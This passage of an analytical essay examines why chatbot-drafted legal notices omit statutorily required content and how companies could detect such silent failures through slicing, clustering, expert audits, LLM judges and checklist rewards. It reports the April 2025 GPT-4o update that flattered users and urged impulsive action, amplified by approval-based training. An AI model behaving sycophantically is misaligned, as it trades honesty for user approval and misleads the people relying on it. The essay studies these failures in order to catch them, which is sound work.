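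The strongest evidence that AI matches lawyers concerns reviewing documents rather than writing them. *A Few Good Clauses* (2026) summarises earlier work in the same series, in which leading models did routine contract review at least as well as human reviewers, and faster and more cheaply. *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025) found that leading models met or exceeded past human pass marks on multiple-choice Indian law exams, but none equalled a top human candidate in long-form writing, where the models failed to follow procedure and the format each court expects. These comparisons set different bars, because a top candidate is much harder to match than a typical lawyer.

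### What causes the omissions

Training on approval is only one possible cause of an incomplete notice. The model may not have learned the relevant law, or may have learned an old version. The current Massachusetts form dates from August 2026 and lists a court order that took effect in June, so a model without web access could easily be out of date. The user may also have left out essential facts, such as an existing repayment agreement. A two-word prompt does not specify the state or the reason for the eviction, so many different notices would fit it.

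The most direct evidence comes from Lauritsen and Westermann (2026), in *In With the Old*, who removed most of these other causes. They gave GPT-4o a list of requirements for a document and a flawed draft that lacked some of them. The model asked questions about what was missing, the researchers answered, and the model rewrote the document. They did this with five drafts of each of three documents:

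| Document | Questions covered every gap | Final text met the requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Tenant's letter about a fault in an apartment | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Contract of sale | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Employment contract with fixed wording | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Any habits GPT-4o had learned in its developer's post-training did not stop it from writing a complete tenant's letter once it had the list of requirements and the facts. This suggests that missing information is a large part of the problem. The test was small, though, and the researchers wrote the drafts, answered the questions and graded the results themselves. They also did not test the model without the list, which is how a landlord who types two words would use it.

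The employment contract is less reassuring because the model often changed wording it should have left alone, for example by adding a date or altering a number. Lauritsen and Westermann observed that the output sometimes reflected the model's own version of such a document rather than the instructions. A notice to quit also contains prescribed wording, so the same tendency could spoil a sentence the user had supplied correctly. This tendency might come from approval training or from the many ordinary contracts in the model's original training text.

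A Japanese study also suggests that a list of requirements helps. *XLaw-JP-27B* (2026) used contracts drafted by a government committee to test a model trained for Japanese law. When the model wrote a contract from a list of agreed terms, it scored 83% for carrying them out. When it reviewed a clause and had to work out which points mattered, it covered only 24% of the points in the official commentary. The frontier model Opus covered 48% on a wider set of clauses. Reviewing and drafting are different tasks, so the list may not explain the whole gap.

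Missing knowledge and missing facts cannot explain every failure either. In the Polish exam, the models had a research system and a full description of the case, but the jury complained that they did not apply the law properly to the facts they had. In a separate test on 101 cases, GPT-4.1 identified details such as filing dates and fees with about 98% accuracy. The feedback experiment described earlier suggests that a model may also leave out content it can supply.

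None of these studies compares a model before and after approval training, so none can show that the training causes omissions. For notices like those Shapiro sees, the short prompt is the simplest explanation, but approval training could make its effects worse. Given the prompt "eviction notice", a model could ask which state the property is in or warn that a court may require an official form. If raters prefer an immediate, tidy letter, approval training could make the model less likely to do either.

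A study could separate the causes of the omissions by having versions of one model from successive training stages write the same letters. The researchers would need a developer that had kept copies from before and after the model's training on human preferences. Lawyers would list the required elements of several dozen kinds of notice, and the researchers would check each letter against the list. They could check for a prescribed sentence by comparing text, and would count an instruction to enclose a form wherever it appeared in the answer. They would vary the prompt at each stage and also ask the model directly what such a notice must contain.

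| Possible cause | Result that would point to it |
|---|---|
| Approval training | With the same prompt, letters contain the element before preference training and lack it afterwards |
| Missing legal knowledge | The model cannot name the element when asked directly, but includes it when given the law |
| Missing facts | The element appears once the prompt includes the facts of the case |
| Short prompt | The element appears once the prompt names the state, the type of notice and the reason for it |

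The researchers would need to test the prompts in every combination, because approval training might matter only when the prompt is short. To detect a fall in the share of complete letters from 80% to 70%, they would need about 290 letters per stage for each type of prompt, and more if many of the letters answered the same request.

Developers often change several things between training stages, so a difference between stages would not prove that training on approval caused the omissions. A stronger test would train two copies of the same model, one on ratings from people who judge letters as ordinary users do, and the other on ratings from people who judge the same letters with the statute beside them. If only the first model left out required elements, the raters' lack of legal knowledge would be the likely cause. If the first model's letters were no less complete than the original model's,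 but the second model's were more complete, approval training would have failed to correct the omissions but would not have caused them.

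## Finding failures that no user reports

A company could run such an experiment only if it already suspected a problem with its legal letters. It is more likely to start with figures for its whole traffic, such as the share of conversations in which users complain, and these barely change when a rare task goes wrong.

### Why overall figures miss the problem

Suppose legal letters make up 1% of conversations, and a new version of the model raises the share of defective letters from 10% to 40%. If nothing else changes, the overall failure rate rises by $0.01 \times 0.30$, or 0.3 percentage points. Suppose also that users visibly react to only 12% of failures, the share that Potts and Sudhof (*Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, 2026) found in real conversations. The reported failure rate then rises by 0.036 percentage points, for example from 2% to 2.036%.

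To compare two versions with failure rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the company needs roughly this many conversations from each:

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so that the test gives a false alarm in one comparison in 20 when nothing has changed. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, the chance of detecting a change that is real. For 2% and 2.036%, the answer is about 2.4 million conversations per version. If lawyers checked only legal letters, about 32 per version would be enough. (The formula gives 29, and a more cautious variant for small samples gives 32.)

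| What the company compares | Old version | New version | Sample needed per version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints in all conversations | 2% | 2.036% | 2.4 million conversations |
| Experts' verdicts on all conversations | 16.7% | 17.0% | 244,000 conversations |
| Complaints about legal letters | 1.2% | 4.8% | 350 letters |
| Experts' verdicts on legal letters | 10% | 40% | 32 letters |

The 16.7% follows from the other assumptions, because 2% is 12% of 16.7%. Most of the saving comes from looking at legal letters separately, which makes even complaints useful. But tenants may complain far less than the average user. If they reported only 1% of defective letters, the company would need about 4,350 letters per version, and if they reported none, no number would be enough.

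For the largest companies, 2.4 million conversations is a small number. Potts and Sudhof cite an estimate that ChatGPT handled 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025. A company of that size could detect a rise of 0.036 points but would have little reason to act on it. If the new version also reduced reported failures on all other tasks by 0.04 points, the overall figure would improve, and the company would conclude that the new version was better.

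### Failures in 100,000 conversations

Potts and Sudhof used WildChat, a public collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users got free access in exchange for letting researchers publish their conversations without names. Potts and Sudhof removed immediate refusals and conversations with labels such as "adversarial" or "explicit", then drew 100,000 English-language conversations at random.

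Language models did the annotation in two stages. First, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each went through the conversations and tagged them with 63 possible signals. Fifty of these concern the chatbot, such as a factual error, and 13 concern the user, such as frustration or a repeated request. Opus 4.6 then received a short report of the tags, without the conversation itself. From this report it decided whether anything had failed and whether the user had reacted. It found a failure in 62,557 conversations:

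| Kind of failure | Conversations | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible: the user gave no sign of a problem | 49,368 | 79% |
| Visible: the user noticed and reacted | 7,632 | 12% |
| Mixed: the user reacted to some problems and missed others | 5,557 | 9% |

Potts and Sudhof conclude that monitoring that relies on overt signals would catch just 12% of failures. It might also catch the mixed conversations, since they contain complaints. If the company in the example caught 21% of failures, the reported rate would rise from 3.5% to 3.563%, and detecting the increase would take about 1.35 million conversations per version instead of 2.4 million.

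In the most common type of invisible failure, the walkaway, the user stops replying before the problem is solved. In a silent mismatch, the answer serves a different goal from the user's but is plausible enough that the user does not object. In a confidence trap, the chatbot confidently states something false and the user accepts it. Each of these three types is more common than visible failure. In rarer types, the conversation drifts off topic, repeats itself or contradicts itself. No type is specific to omissions. The annotating models might label a void notice a silent mismatch, or a success if they lacked information about the statute.

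The 79% figure probably overstates how often users fail to notice. In 63% of the conversations the user wrote only one message, so they had no later turn in which to object. In conversations with more turns, 50% of failures were invisible. Some walkaways may also have been satisfied users, because someone who copies a good enough answer and closes the window leaves the same record as someone who gives up.

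The annotation has weaknesses too. In a test on 10,000 conversations, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 agreed on 94% of their verdicts about failure when both worked from the same report of tags, but on only 86% when they judged from the conversations alone. They agreed less on the tags most relevant to letters. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.49 for factual errors and 0.48 for answers that delivered too little. Even perfect agreement would not show that the verdicts were right, since both models could make the same mistake about the law.

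The chatbots in WildChat were GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, so Potts and Sudhof also gave 2,000 of the single-message prompts to Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4. The failure rate fell from 41.7% for the original answers to under 10% for the newer models. Most of the remaining failures were still invisible, but this was almost inevitable with single messages. The fall in the failure rate is more informative, though it may be overstated because Opus 4.6 judged its own answers and those of comparable models. Potts and Sudhof acknowledge that their method may have worked well on WildChat partly because the annotators were much more capable than the chatbots they judged.

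The original chatbots went ahead without clarifying the request in 39.5% of the 2,000 conversations, while Sonnet 4.6 did so in 21.7%. This change matters for prompts as short as "eviction notice". Sonnet 4.6 also delivered more than the user had asked for in 27.9% of the conversations, up from 17.2% for the original chatbots, which might help a user who needs an enclosure but doesn't know to ask for it.

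Among the ten most common fields, which did not include law, visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where many users are experts and can test the result. Silent mismatches were associated with creative writing, and confidence traps with fields that depend on factual knowledge. Potts and Sudhof suggest worrying about fields with few visible failures, because users there are not pointing out the errors.

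How much users complain also depends on who they are. In *A paradox of AI fluency*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used a language model to rate how skilfully users worked with the chatbot in conversations up to July 2025. The last row of the table below is the product of the two rows above it.

| | Least fluent users | Most fluent users |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with a failure | 24% | 64% |
| Share of those failures that were visible | 12% | 59% |
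| Conversations with a visible failure | 3% | 38% |

The most fluent users had 2.7 times as many failures per conversation as the least fluent users, partly because they brought harder tasks. But they had about 13 times as many visible failures. A company that ranked problems by number of complaints would therefore mostly fix the problems of fluent users.

The method partly creates this link between fluency and visible failures, because the model counted passive acceptance as a sign of low fluency, and a user who accepts everything cannot produce a visible failure. Fluency here means skill with chatbots, not knowledge of the subject, so a fluent user could revise a notice five times and still not know that it needs a particular sentence.

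### The update that passed its tests

A company can also miss a failure that affects ordinary conversations, as OpenAI did with an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model in April 2025. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it on April 28. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The thumbs-rating reward was one of several changes OpenAI had made, along with changes to memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes may have caused the problem in combination, and that user feedback had probably amplified it because such feedback can favour agreeable answers. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from the days after the withdrawal, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

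Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests, including those of the model's behaviour, generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. No release test measured sycophancy, the habit of pleasing the user at the expense of honesty. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but testers did not explicitly name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. Those impressions were the only reason to hold back the update. OpenAI released it because users had responded well, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

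The user trial was a weak check on this change because such trials rely partly on thumbs ratings, the same signal OpenAI had added to training. A model trained to win approval should do well in a trial that measures approval, even if its answers have become worse.

OpenAI then promised to let problems such as hallucination, deception and unreliability block a release even when user trials look good. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing and, in some cases, let volunteers try a model early. It also promised to explain known limitations when announcing updates, even small ones. In its first account, it had said it was revising how it used feedback to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

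Most of these measures would be less effective at finding faults in legal letters. Flattery can appear in almost any conversation, and OpenAI recognised the problem within two days of the full release by watching early use and feedback. Defective notices would reach far fewer people, most of whom would not know to object. A hands-on tester would find the fault only by asking for a notice and knowing what the statute requires. Tracking long-term satisfaction is the exception, because a landlord whose case fails may well be dissatisfied, even if he does not know that the letter was to blame.

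### Choosing slices by task and by stakes

A company can work from 32 letters instead of millions of conversations only if it already measures legal letters as a slice, meaning a defined subset of requests with its own failure rate. The obvious start is to choose slices by task. In the June edition of its Economic Index, a series on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) sorts conversations into more than 30 categories by what Claude produced. Explanations make up 17% of conversations, and documents and reports 15%.

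Categories this broad still dilute a rare failure. If all the legal letters in the example fell under documents and reports, the rise in their failure rate from 10% to 40% would raise the category's rate by only 2 points. If the category's rate had started at 10%, experts would need to check about 3,800 documents per version to detect the change.

Another way to choose is by stakes. Anthropic (2026) reports on a pilot in which three outside research groups studied conversations with Claude. Researchers at Stanford found that over half of the conversations involved consequential work, meaning work that affects other people or is hard to undo. People were most likely to bring such work when they wanted professional guidance, particularly on legal or financial questions.

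Since over half of all conversations involve consequential work, stakes alone do not narrow the search much. It also helps to ask whether the user could notice a failure. A programmer usually sees that a program has crashed, however much depends on it, while a landlord seldom sees that a notice lacks a legally required sentence. Housing lawyers and court clerks could list tasks where users would miss such failures without reading any conversations, for example by going through statutes that prescribe wording. Making the list takes little work, but it covers only the failures its authors think of.

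A company could also weight each failure by its cost. Suppose an ordinary failure wastes a dollar's worth of the user's time and a defective letter costs $2,000 in delay. In 1,000 conversations from the earlier example, the old version produces one defective letter and about 166 other failures, at a total cost of $2,166. The new version produces four defective letters, which raises the total to $8,166. The weighted figure nearly quadruples, while the unweighted failure rate rises from 16.7% to 17.0%. The company would still need someone to identify the defective letters, and the result would depend heavily on the costs it assumed.

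### Grouping conversations without reading them

Automatic grouping can reveal tasks that nobody thought to list. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the system Anthropic uses for this, since renamed Anthropic Insights. A model reads each conversation in a sample and answers a question about it, such as what task the user wanted done, leaving out private details. The system turns each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings have similar numbers, and then groups answers with similar numbers. Another model writes a title and summary for each group. Analysts see the summaries and the size of each group but not the conversations.

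Tamkin and colleagues estimated that running the method on 100,000 conversations would cost only $48.81. They also tested it on 19,476 invented conversations with known topics, and it assigned 94% to the right broad category.

Clio is less suited to rare tasks because it protects privacy partly by discarding groups with too few conversations or accounts. In Anthropic's pilot, each study covered about 250,000 conversations. If 1% of those were about legal letters, and 1% of the letters were notices under a particular statute, the sample would contain 25 such notices, too few to form a group if the minimum size were 50. They might instead be placed in a larger group about legal letters in general, where their failures would again be diluted. At the 2024 price, a sample of 2.5 million conversations would cost about $1,220 and contain 250 such notices.

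Anthropic plans to raise the minimum sizes substantially in future studies because of an audit described in its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026). Privacy specialists at Imperial College London tried to identify users from the pilot's results. They could not, but they did link one group to a popular open-source project. For its own safety investigations, Anthropic runs Clio without these minimums and restricts the results to a few authorised staff. It could examine rare tasks in the same way, but its employees would then see more of its users' private details.

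These protections have no mathematical guarantee. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio by planting conversations in its data. They recovered the medical history from up to 65% of the invented patient conversations they targeted. Anthropic considers it extremely difficult to plant conversations this way in its live system.

Differential privacy does give a guarantee. It limits how much the presence of any one conversation can change the probability of any published result. *Urania* (2025) applied it to summaries of chatbot conversations, and later systems have improved on the results, but rare tasks again suffer most. In the system that Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *SHIP*, describe, a category found in the data survives only if its count, after the system adds random noise, exceeds the threshold

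$$\tau = 1 + \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(1-\delta)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the amount of noise, $\delta$ is a small allowance for the guarantee to fail, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma = 10$ and $\delta$ at one in a million, the threshold is about 49 conversations. If analysts want three attributes, such as task, field and country, each at three levels of detail, the system must split the same privacy budget nine ways. This triples $\sigma$ and raises the threshold to about 156.

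*CALLIOPE* (Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues, 2026) builds topics from keywords and suppresses rare ones, so stricter privacy produces broader topics. Chen and colleagues partly make up for lost categories by prompting a language model to suggest more from its general knowledge. Such a model might well suggest statutory notices, but housing lawyers could do so with more certainty.

### Searching for clusters of error

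A group of legal letters shows that people ask for them, but not whether they are defective. To find groups where errors concentrate, a company can compare two scores that ought to agree. Tamkin and colleagues did this with the classifiers that flag harmful conversations at Anthropic. They had Claude rate how concerning each conversation was, then compared each group's average rating with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures had a correlation of 0.71. In the groups where they differed, the classifiers often flagged harmless requests for résumé help or missed translations of sexually explicit text.

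The same comparison could work with user approval and a separate estimate of whether the answer succeeded. Groups with high approval and low estimated success would be the most likely to contain invisible failures. Anthropic (2026) already collects such an estimate. For the January edition of its Economic Index, it had Claude assess from anonymised transcripts how successful Claude had been at the task. Distributional preference learning, by contrast, detects disagreement among raters, so it would find nothing if they all missed the same fault.

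The estimate of success is the weak point, because a model that does not know the statute may rate a void notice highly. A model can also report too many problems. Anthropic warns that if researchers ask Claude to name a problem in every conversation, it will always find one, however small, and recommends offering an explicit "nothing notable" option.

Such mistakes are hard to spot when nobody can read the conversations. The outside researchers in Anthropic's pilot first tried their questions on WildChat, where they could check the answers. Some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic, which is less casual and less focused on creative writing. The privacy reviews slowed the pilot and took a lot of staff time, so the researchers could not keep revising their questions as Anthropic's own teams do.

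Searching many groups also produces false alarms. If a company compares two versions on 1,000 groups at 5% significance and nothing has changed, about 50 groups will appear to have changed. To keep the chance of any false alarm at 5%, experts would have to check about 98 documents per group from each version instead of 32, or 196,000 in total. If the company first used an automatic score to pick the 20 most suspicious groups, experts could check 61 fresh documents per group from each version, or 2,440 in total, but they would not see any failing group that the score missed.

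### Expert audits and outcomes

If a lawyer takes half an hour per letter and charges $200 an hour, reviewing the 64 letters needed to compare two versions costs $6,400. Reviewing the 2,440 documents from 20 groups would cost $244,000 at the same rate. A large company can afford that, though perhaps not for every small update. Lawyers also miss defects, and if they noticed only half of the defective letters and raised no false alarms, the measured defect rates would be 5% and 20%, and the company would need 76 letters per version instead of 32.

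Real letters contain names, debts and disputes, so a company would need permission to show them to outside lawyers. It could have the lawyers write the prompts instead, but they would probably include details that an ordinary landlord leaves out. Even with the real letter, a lawyer could not tell whether the user forgot to mention an earlier repayment agreement.

The company could learn more about such letters by asking users later whether the court had accepted their notice. Anthropic has shown that it can link survey answers to use of Claude. It asked users about their work and expectations, then matched about 9,700 respondents to samples of their sessions through a system that protects their privacy. The survey did not ask whether a particular document had worked. Its respondents were also not typical of the population, since about 30% worked in computing and mathematics, compared with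 4% of American workers.

People whose notices failed might be more willing to answer the survey than people whose notices worked. If 20% of the first group replied and 5% of the second, a true failure rate of 10% would look like 31%, and a true rate of 40% would look like 73%. The survey would exaggerate both rates but would still show which version failed more often, as long as each group's response rate stayed the same.

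Outcomes also arrive late. A court may take months to reject a notice, and OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, so the company might have replaced the faulty version before it heard of the failure. Users may also have caused the rejection themselves by editing the notice or leaving out an enclosure that the chatbot told them to add. A company could identify some of these cases by asking for the final document as well as the result, but it would get fewer replies.

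Some defective notices cause no failure that the user would report. If a tenant receives a void notice and moves out without contesting it, the landlord will say the letter worked. The tenant has lost a home she could have kept for longer, but she was not the chatbot's user, so the company would not think to ask her.

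## Checking a document for missing content

If neither the landlord nor the tenant will report a void notice, the company has to find the fault in the text before anyone sends it. Lawyers cannot read every letter, so the company can use a cheaper substitute called an LLM judge, a language model that a developer prompts to check another model's output. The obvious prompt is "Is anything missing?", but the judges of medical notes mentioned earlier did badly on that kind of question.

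### Why models overlook gaps

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tests the simplest version of the task. The researchers removed about 10% of the lines from poems, number sequences and GitHub code changes, then gave each model the original and the shortened version and asked which lines were missing. The test has 4,302 examples, averaging about 5,000 tokens each. A simple file-comparison program could solve it.

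They scored the answers with F1, which combines precision $P$ (the share of reported lines that were really missing) with recall $R$ (the share of missing lines that the model reported):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

A model that listed every line of the original would have perfect recall but a low F1, because most of those lines would not be missing.

| Model | Poems | Number sequences | Code changes | Average |
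|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 87.3 | 95.4 | 30.9 | 71.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 72.7 | 96.0 | 40.0 | 69.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.3 | 57.5 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| GPT-4o | 38.4 | 48.1 | 39.4 | 42.0 |

The three models the researchers tested scored 73.5, 32.8 and 30.2 at finding lines missing from the poems, but about 99.5 at finding stray lines inserted into them. Models also tended to do worse when fewer lines were missing, so they may be especially likely to overlook a single sentence missing from a letter.

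Fu and colleagues suspect the attention mechanism of the transformer, the type of neural network behind these models. At each position $i$ in the text, the network computes a query $q_i$ and compares it with a key $k_j$ for every position $j$ that it can draw on. The comparison sets the weight of position $j$:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_m e^{q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d}}}$$

Here $d$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors. The weights over the text that is present sum to one. A query can match the keys of an inserted line, but a deleted line leaves no keys to match, so it can't receive any weight.

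To test this, they marked each gap with the words "missing line". The average score rose from 66.9 to 83.3 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet without reasoning, from 35.5 to 52.1 for GPT-4.1 mini and from 40.2 to 62.1 for Llama 4 Maverick. The gains fit the explanation but don't establish it, because a marker would help any reader by showing where to look.

Transformers can also represent the absence of something specific. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) describes a feature that a certain word normally activates, unless the word "twitter" also appears and draws attention away from it. When the feature is active, it therefore indicates that "twitter" is absent. This suggests that models may be better at checking whether a specific item is missing than at finding what is missing without being told what to look for.

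Newer models do better on the benchmark. *Croissant Tasks* (2026), a project on reproducing AI tests automatically, reports results for Claude Sonnet 4 on 3,278 examples. The model scored 98.6 on poems, 100 on number sequences and 44.7 on code changes, an average of 81.1. On code changes it found 99.9% of the missing lines, but it listed 13.1 lines per example when only 3.8 were missing. A first run had produced much worse scores, so the researchers split the test into batches and repeated the faulty ones. Claude Sonnet 4 is a 2025 model, and the public AbsenceBench leaderboard still has Gemini 2.5 Flash in first place, so neither source shows how well current models do.

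### Judging notes without a complete version

Missing content is harder to find in a letter because the checker has no complete version to compare it with. Fox and colleagues studied this problem with AI scribes, which draft clinical notes from consultations. In their tests, the judge sees the transcript and the draft note.

The researchers needed pairs of notes that differed by one known error. Notes written by clinicians could not serve as the correct versions, because all 98 that they audited had at least one material discrepancy with the transcript. Instead, a model listed the facts in each transcript, three model critics audited the list, and the researchers used it to repair the clinician's note. In a blind test on invented consultations, this method recovered 646 of the 650 facts that human authors had listed.

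The researchers then removed one fact from each repaired note. This was difficult because 32% of the facts appeared in more than one place. Only 71 of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact passed a check. The finished benchmark has 500 pairs. The flawed note lacks a fact in 298 pairs and contains an added or altered one in the other 202. The main results use 495 pairs from 112 consultations.

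For each judge, the researchers measured paired discrimination, the chance that the flawed note scores below its correct twin, with ties counting half:

$$P(s_{\text{flawed}} < s_{\text{correct}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(s_{\text{flawed}} = s_{\text{correct}})$$

The eight judge designs covered every combination of three choices: whether to check only that the transcript supports the note or also that the note is complete, whether to answer yes or no or give a score out of 10, and whether to judge once or eight times. A judge that guessed would get 0.5. The eight designs reached 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions.

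In real use, a judge is given one note without its paired version, so its detection rate (the share of flawed notes it flags) and false-alarm rate (the share of correct notes it flags) also matter. The yes-or-no judges that checked completeness flagged 40–42% of the notes with omissions, but also 32% of the complete ones. The best of the judges that gave scores flagged 8.3% of the notes with omissions and 6.5% of the complete ones.

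None of the usual remedies produced a usable judge. Asking about completeness, using a finer scale or judging eight times raised paired discrimination by only about 0.04 to 0.05. The prompt of one judge already in commercial use included a line saying that omissions were not errors. Deleting that line lowered detection from 16.4% to 13.1%, while adding an instruction to report omissions raised it to 25.6%. With every wording, the judge also flagged 12.1% of the complete notes. GEPA, a program that rewrites prompts automatically, improved the best judge's paired discrimination by only 0.004 on new consultations.

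These judges answered without step-by-step reasoning, which many current models use. With it, one judge's score on omissions rose from 0.57 to 0.67, but its scores on added and altered content rose even more. The choice of model also matters. On a Gemini model, two of the designs scored 0.55 and 0.68 on omissions and about 0.95 on other errors. The better one detected about 20% of the notes with omissions at a false-alarm rate below 4%, so some newer judges may be useful even with the open question.

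### Listing the facts and checking each one

Detection improved when the researchers replaced the open question with many closed ones. Their pipeline works in four steps:

1. A model reads the transcript, without seeing the note, and lists about 39 facts.
2. An audit removes unsupported and duplicate facts and grades the rest as critical, supporting or peripheral.
3. A model checks whether the note contains each fact.
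4. The system flags the note if any critical fact is missing.

A second version does the listing and checking in a single prompt, which GEPA wrote. With this prompt, the model needs room to reason and returns a score out of 10. The researchers treated any score below 10 as a flag.

| | Pipeline | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Detection, all omissions | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Detection, critical omissions | 39.7% | 58.9% |
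| False alarms | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.05 |
| What a flag contains | the missing fact and its severity | a score |

If one note in ten has an omission, about half of the pipeline's flags and about 40% of the single prompt's would be correct, so a flag from either version is worth following up. But a note that the pipeline passed would still have a 7.9% chance of an omission, only slightly below the 10% for all notes.

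Asking for a separate verdict on each fact helps more than just giving the judge a list. When the researchers gave an ordinary judge the pipeline's list but still asked for one overall score, its paired discrimination rose from 0.57 to 0.63. Separate verdicts on a similar list reached 0.79. Averaging those verdicts loses much of the benefit, because one missing fact among about 38 barely changes the average. On a subset of the notes, at a false-alarm rate of 2.1%, a threshold on the average caught 7.6% of the notes with omissions, while flagging any missing critical fact caught 20.6%.

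Both versions fail when a fact is missing from its proper place but appears elsewhere in the note. For example, an allergy might be missing from the patient's history but appear in the treatment plan. Of 57 such notes, the pipeline flagged none and the single prompt flagged four, about the rate at which it flags complete notes. Even if nothing counts as missing from these notes, a hurried reader might overlook the fact, because in about 90% of cases the remaining mention was under a different heading.

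Real notes were also harder to check than constructed ones. The researchers tested the pipeline and the single prompt on 261 notes from *One note in three* (2026), their companion study of three commercial scribes. The pipeline flagged 51.7% of the notes with a confirmed omission and 22.4% of those with no confirmed fault. The single prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2%, respectively. Some of these false alarms may be real omissions that the companion study missed. With a new threshold, the single prompt flagged 32.2% of the notes with a confirmed omission, at a false-alarm rate of 5.2%. A company would therefore have to recalibrate such a checker on its own documents. No independent clinician has confirmed that the benchmark's omissions would count as faults in practice.

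### Learning from past documents what to include

The pipeline relies on a model to identify the critical facts. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) instead relied on clinicians' past decisions. They trained a small model on 5,000 hospital admissions to predict which sentences from a patient's record a clinician would cover in the summary of the stay. For a new admission, the system picks the 100 sentences a clinician would be most likely to cover, and a language model checks whether an AI-written summary covers each one.

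OmitEHR was compared with a pipeline in which GPT-5-mini rated the importance of each sentence. Two clinicians reviewed the ten highest-ranked omissions from each system for 25 summaries, without knowing which system had found them.

| Clinicians who confirmed a meaningful omission | OmitEHR | GPT-5-mini pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 141 of 250 (56%) | 83 of 250 (33%) |
| Both | 71 of 250 (28%) | 17 of 250 (7%) |

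Past practice was clearly the better guide here, but both clinicians confirmed only half of the 141 omissions that at least one of them accepted. What a summary should contain is partly a matter of judgment. The review measured whether the flags were right, but not how many omissions each system missed. The clinicians also saw a model-written explanation with each candidate omission, which may have made them more likely to accept it.

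Past legal notices are a risky guide to what a new one should include. If landlords have often left out a required form, a model that learns from their notices will treat the form as unnecessary. Notices that courts accepted would make better examples, but they would not reflect recent changes in the law.

### A checklist for a legal notice

The clinical methods check whether a document includes the content of a source text. A landlord's conversation with a chatbot can supply the tenant's name and the rent owed, but it does not contain the statute. A model that checked a notice against every fact in the conversation could therefore pass one that lacked the sentence the statute prescribes. That requirement has to come from the law or from a lawyer who knows it.

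Suppose a Massachusetts landlord writes on June 1, "eviction notice, tenant owes $2,400". The model drafts a polite letter, for delivery that day, that asks the tenant to pay $2,400 or leave by June 10. A checklist built from the requirements described earlier would give these results:

| Question | Where the requirement comes from | How to check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the notice state the rent owed? | The landlord's message | Compare the figures | Yes |
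| Does the tenant get at least fourteen days? | The statute | Count the days | No, nine |
| Does the notice contain the prescribed sentence about paying within ten days? | The statute | Compare the text | No |
| Does the answer tell the landlord to enclose the current official form and keep proof of delivery? | The statute and state instructions | Read the whole answer | No |
| Have the two sides agreed on repayment? | The official form | Ask the landlord | Unknown |
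| Does the federal 30-day rule apply? | Federal law | Ask about the property | Unknown |

An ordinary program can count the days and compare the prescribed sentence with the draft, which avoids the weakness that AbsenceBench exposed. No checker could answer the last two questions from the draft, so the chatbot would have to ask the landlord. Each question must also specify where the element belongs, or a checker might accept a prescribed sentence that appears in the chatbot's accompanying remarks but not in the notice.

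The case for applying this method to law rests mostly on reasoning rather than testing. The closest legal test is Lauritsen and Westermann's small one, described earlier, in which GPT-4o compared flawed drafts with a list of requirements. All the drafts had gaps, so the test gives no false-alarm rate. A legal checklist could work better than the clinical pipeline because a lawyer can decide in advance which elements are essential. It would still fail if the system used an outdated list or one for another state.

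The clinical results also cast some doubt on the contract-drafting study described earlier, in which completeness was not among the models' worst dimensions. Narayanan and Singh's rubric contains only a general question about completeness and does not list the required elements of each clause. Judges in the clinical study answered open questions like this poorly. Even a judge that split its verdict into several named criteria scored only 0.57 on omissions, against 0.89 on added or altered content. The contract judges may therefore have overlooked some missing exceptions.

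### Using the checklist as a reward

A developer can also use a checklist to train the model that writes the letters. If $c_i(x,y)$ is 1 when a grader finds item $i$ in answer $y$ and 0 when it does not, and $w_i$ is the item's weight, the reward is

$$R(x,y) = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,c_i(x,y)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

This rewards a required statement even if no ordinary rater knows the law requires it. In the earlier example, no rater notices the gap and the short letter scores 1 point higher, so at $\beta = 5$ the trained model writes the complete letter only 0.7% of the time. If a perfect grader adds a bonus of $\lambda$ points when it finds the statement, the complete letter's share becomes $\sigma(5(\lambda - 1))$, which is 8% for a bonus of 0.5 and 92% for a bonus of 1.5.

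Real graders make mistakes. If the grader notices a missing statement with probability $d$ and wrongly reports one missing with probability $f$, the complete letter's average lead is

$$\lambda(d - f) - 1$$

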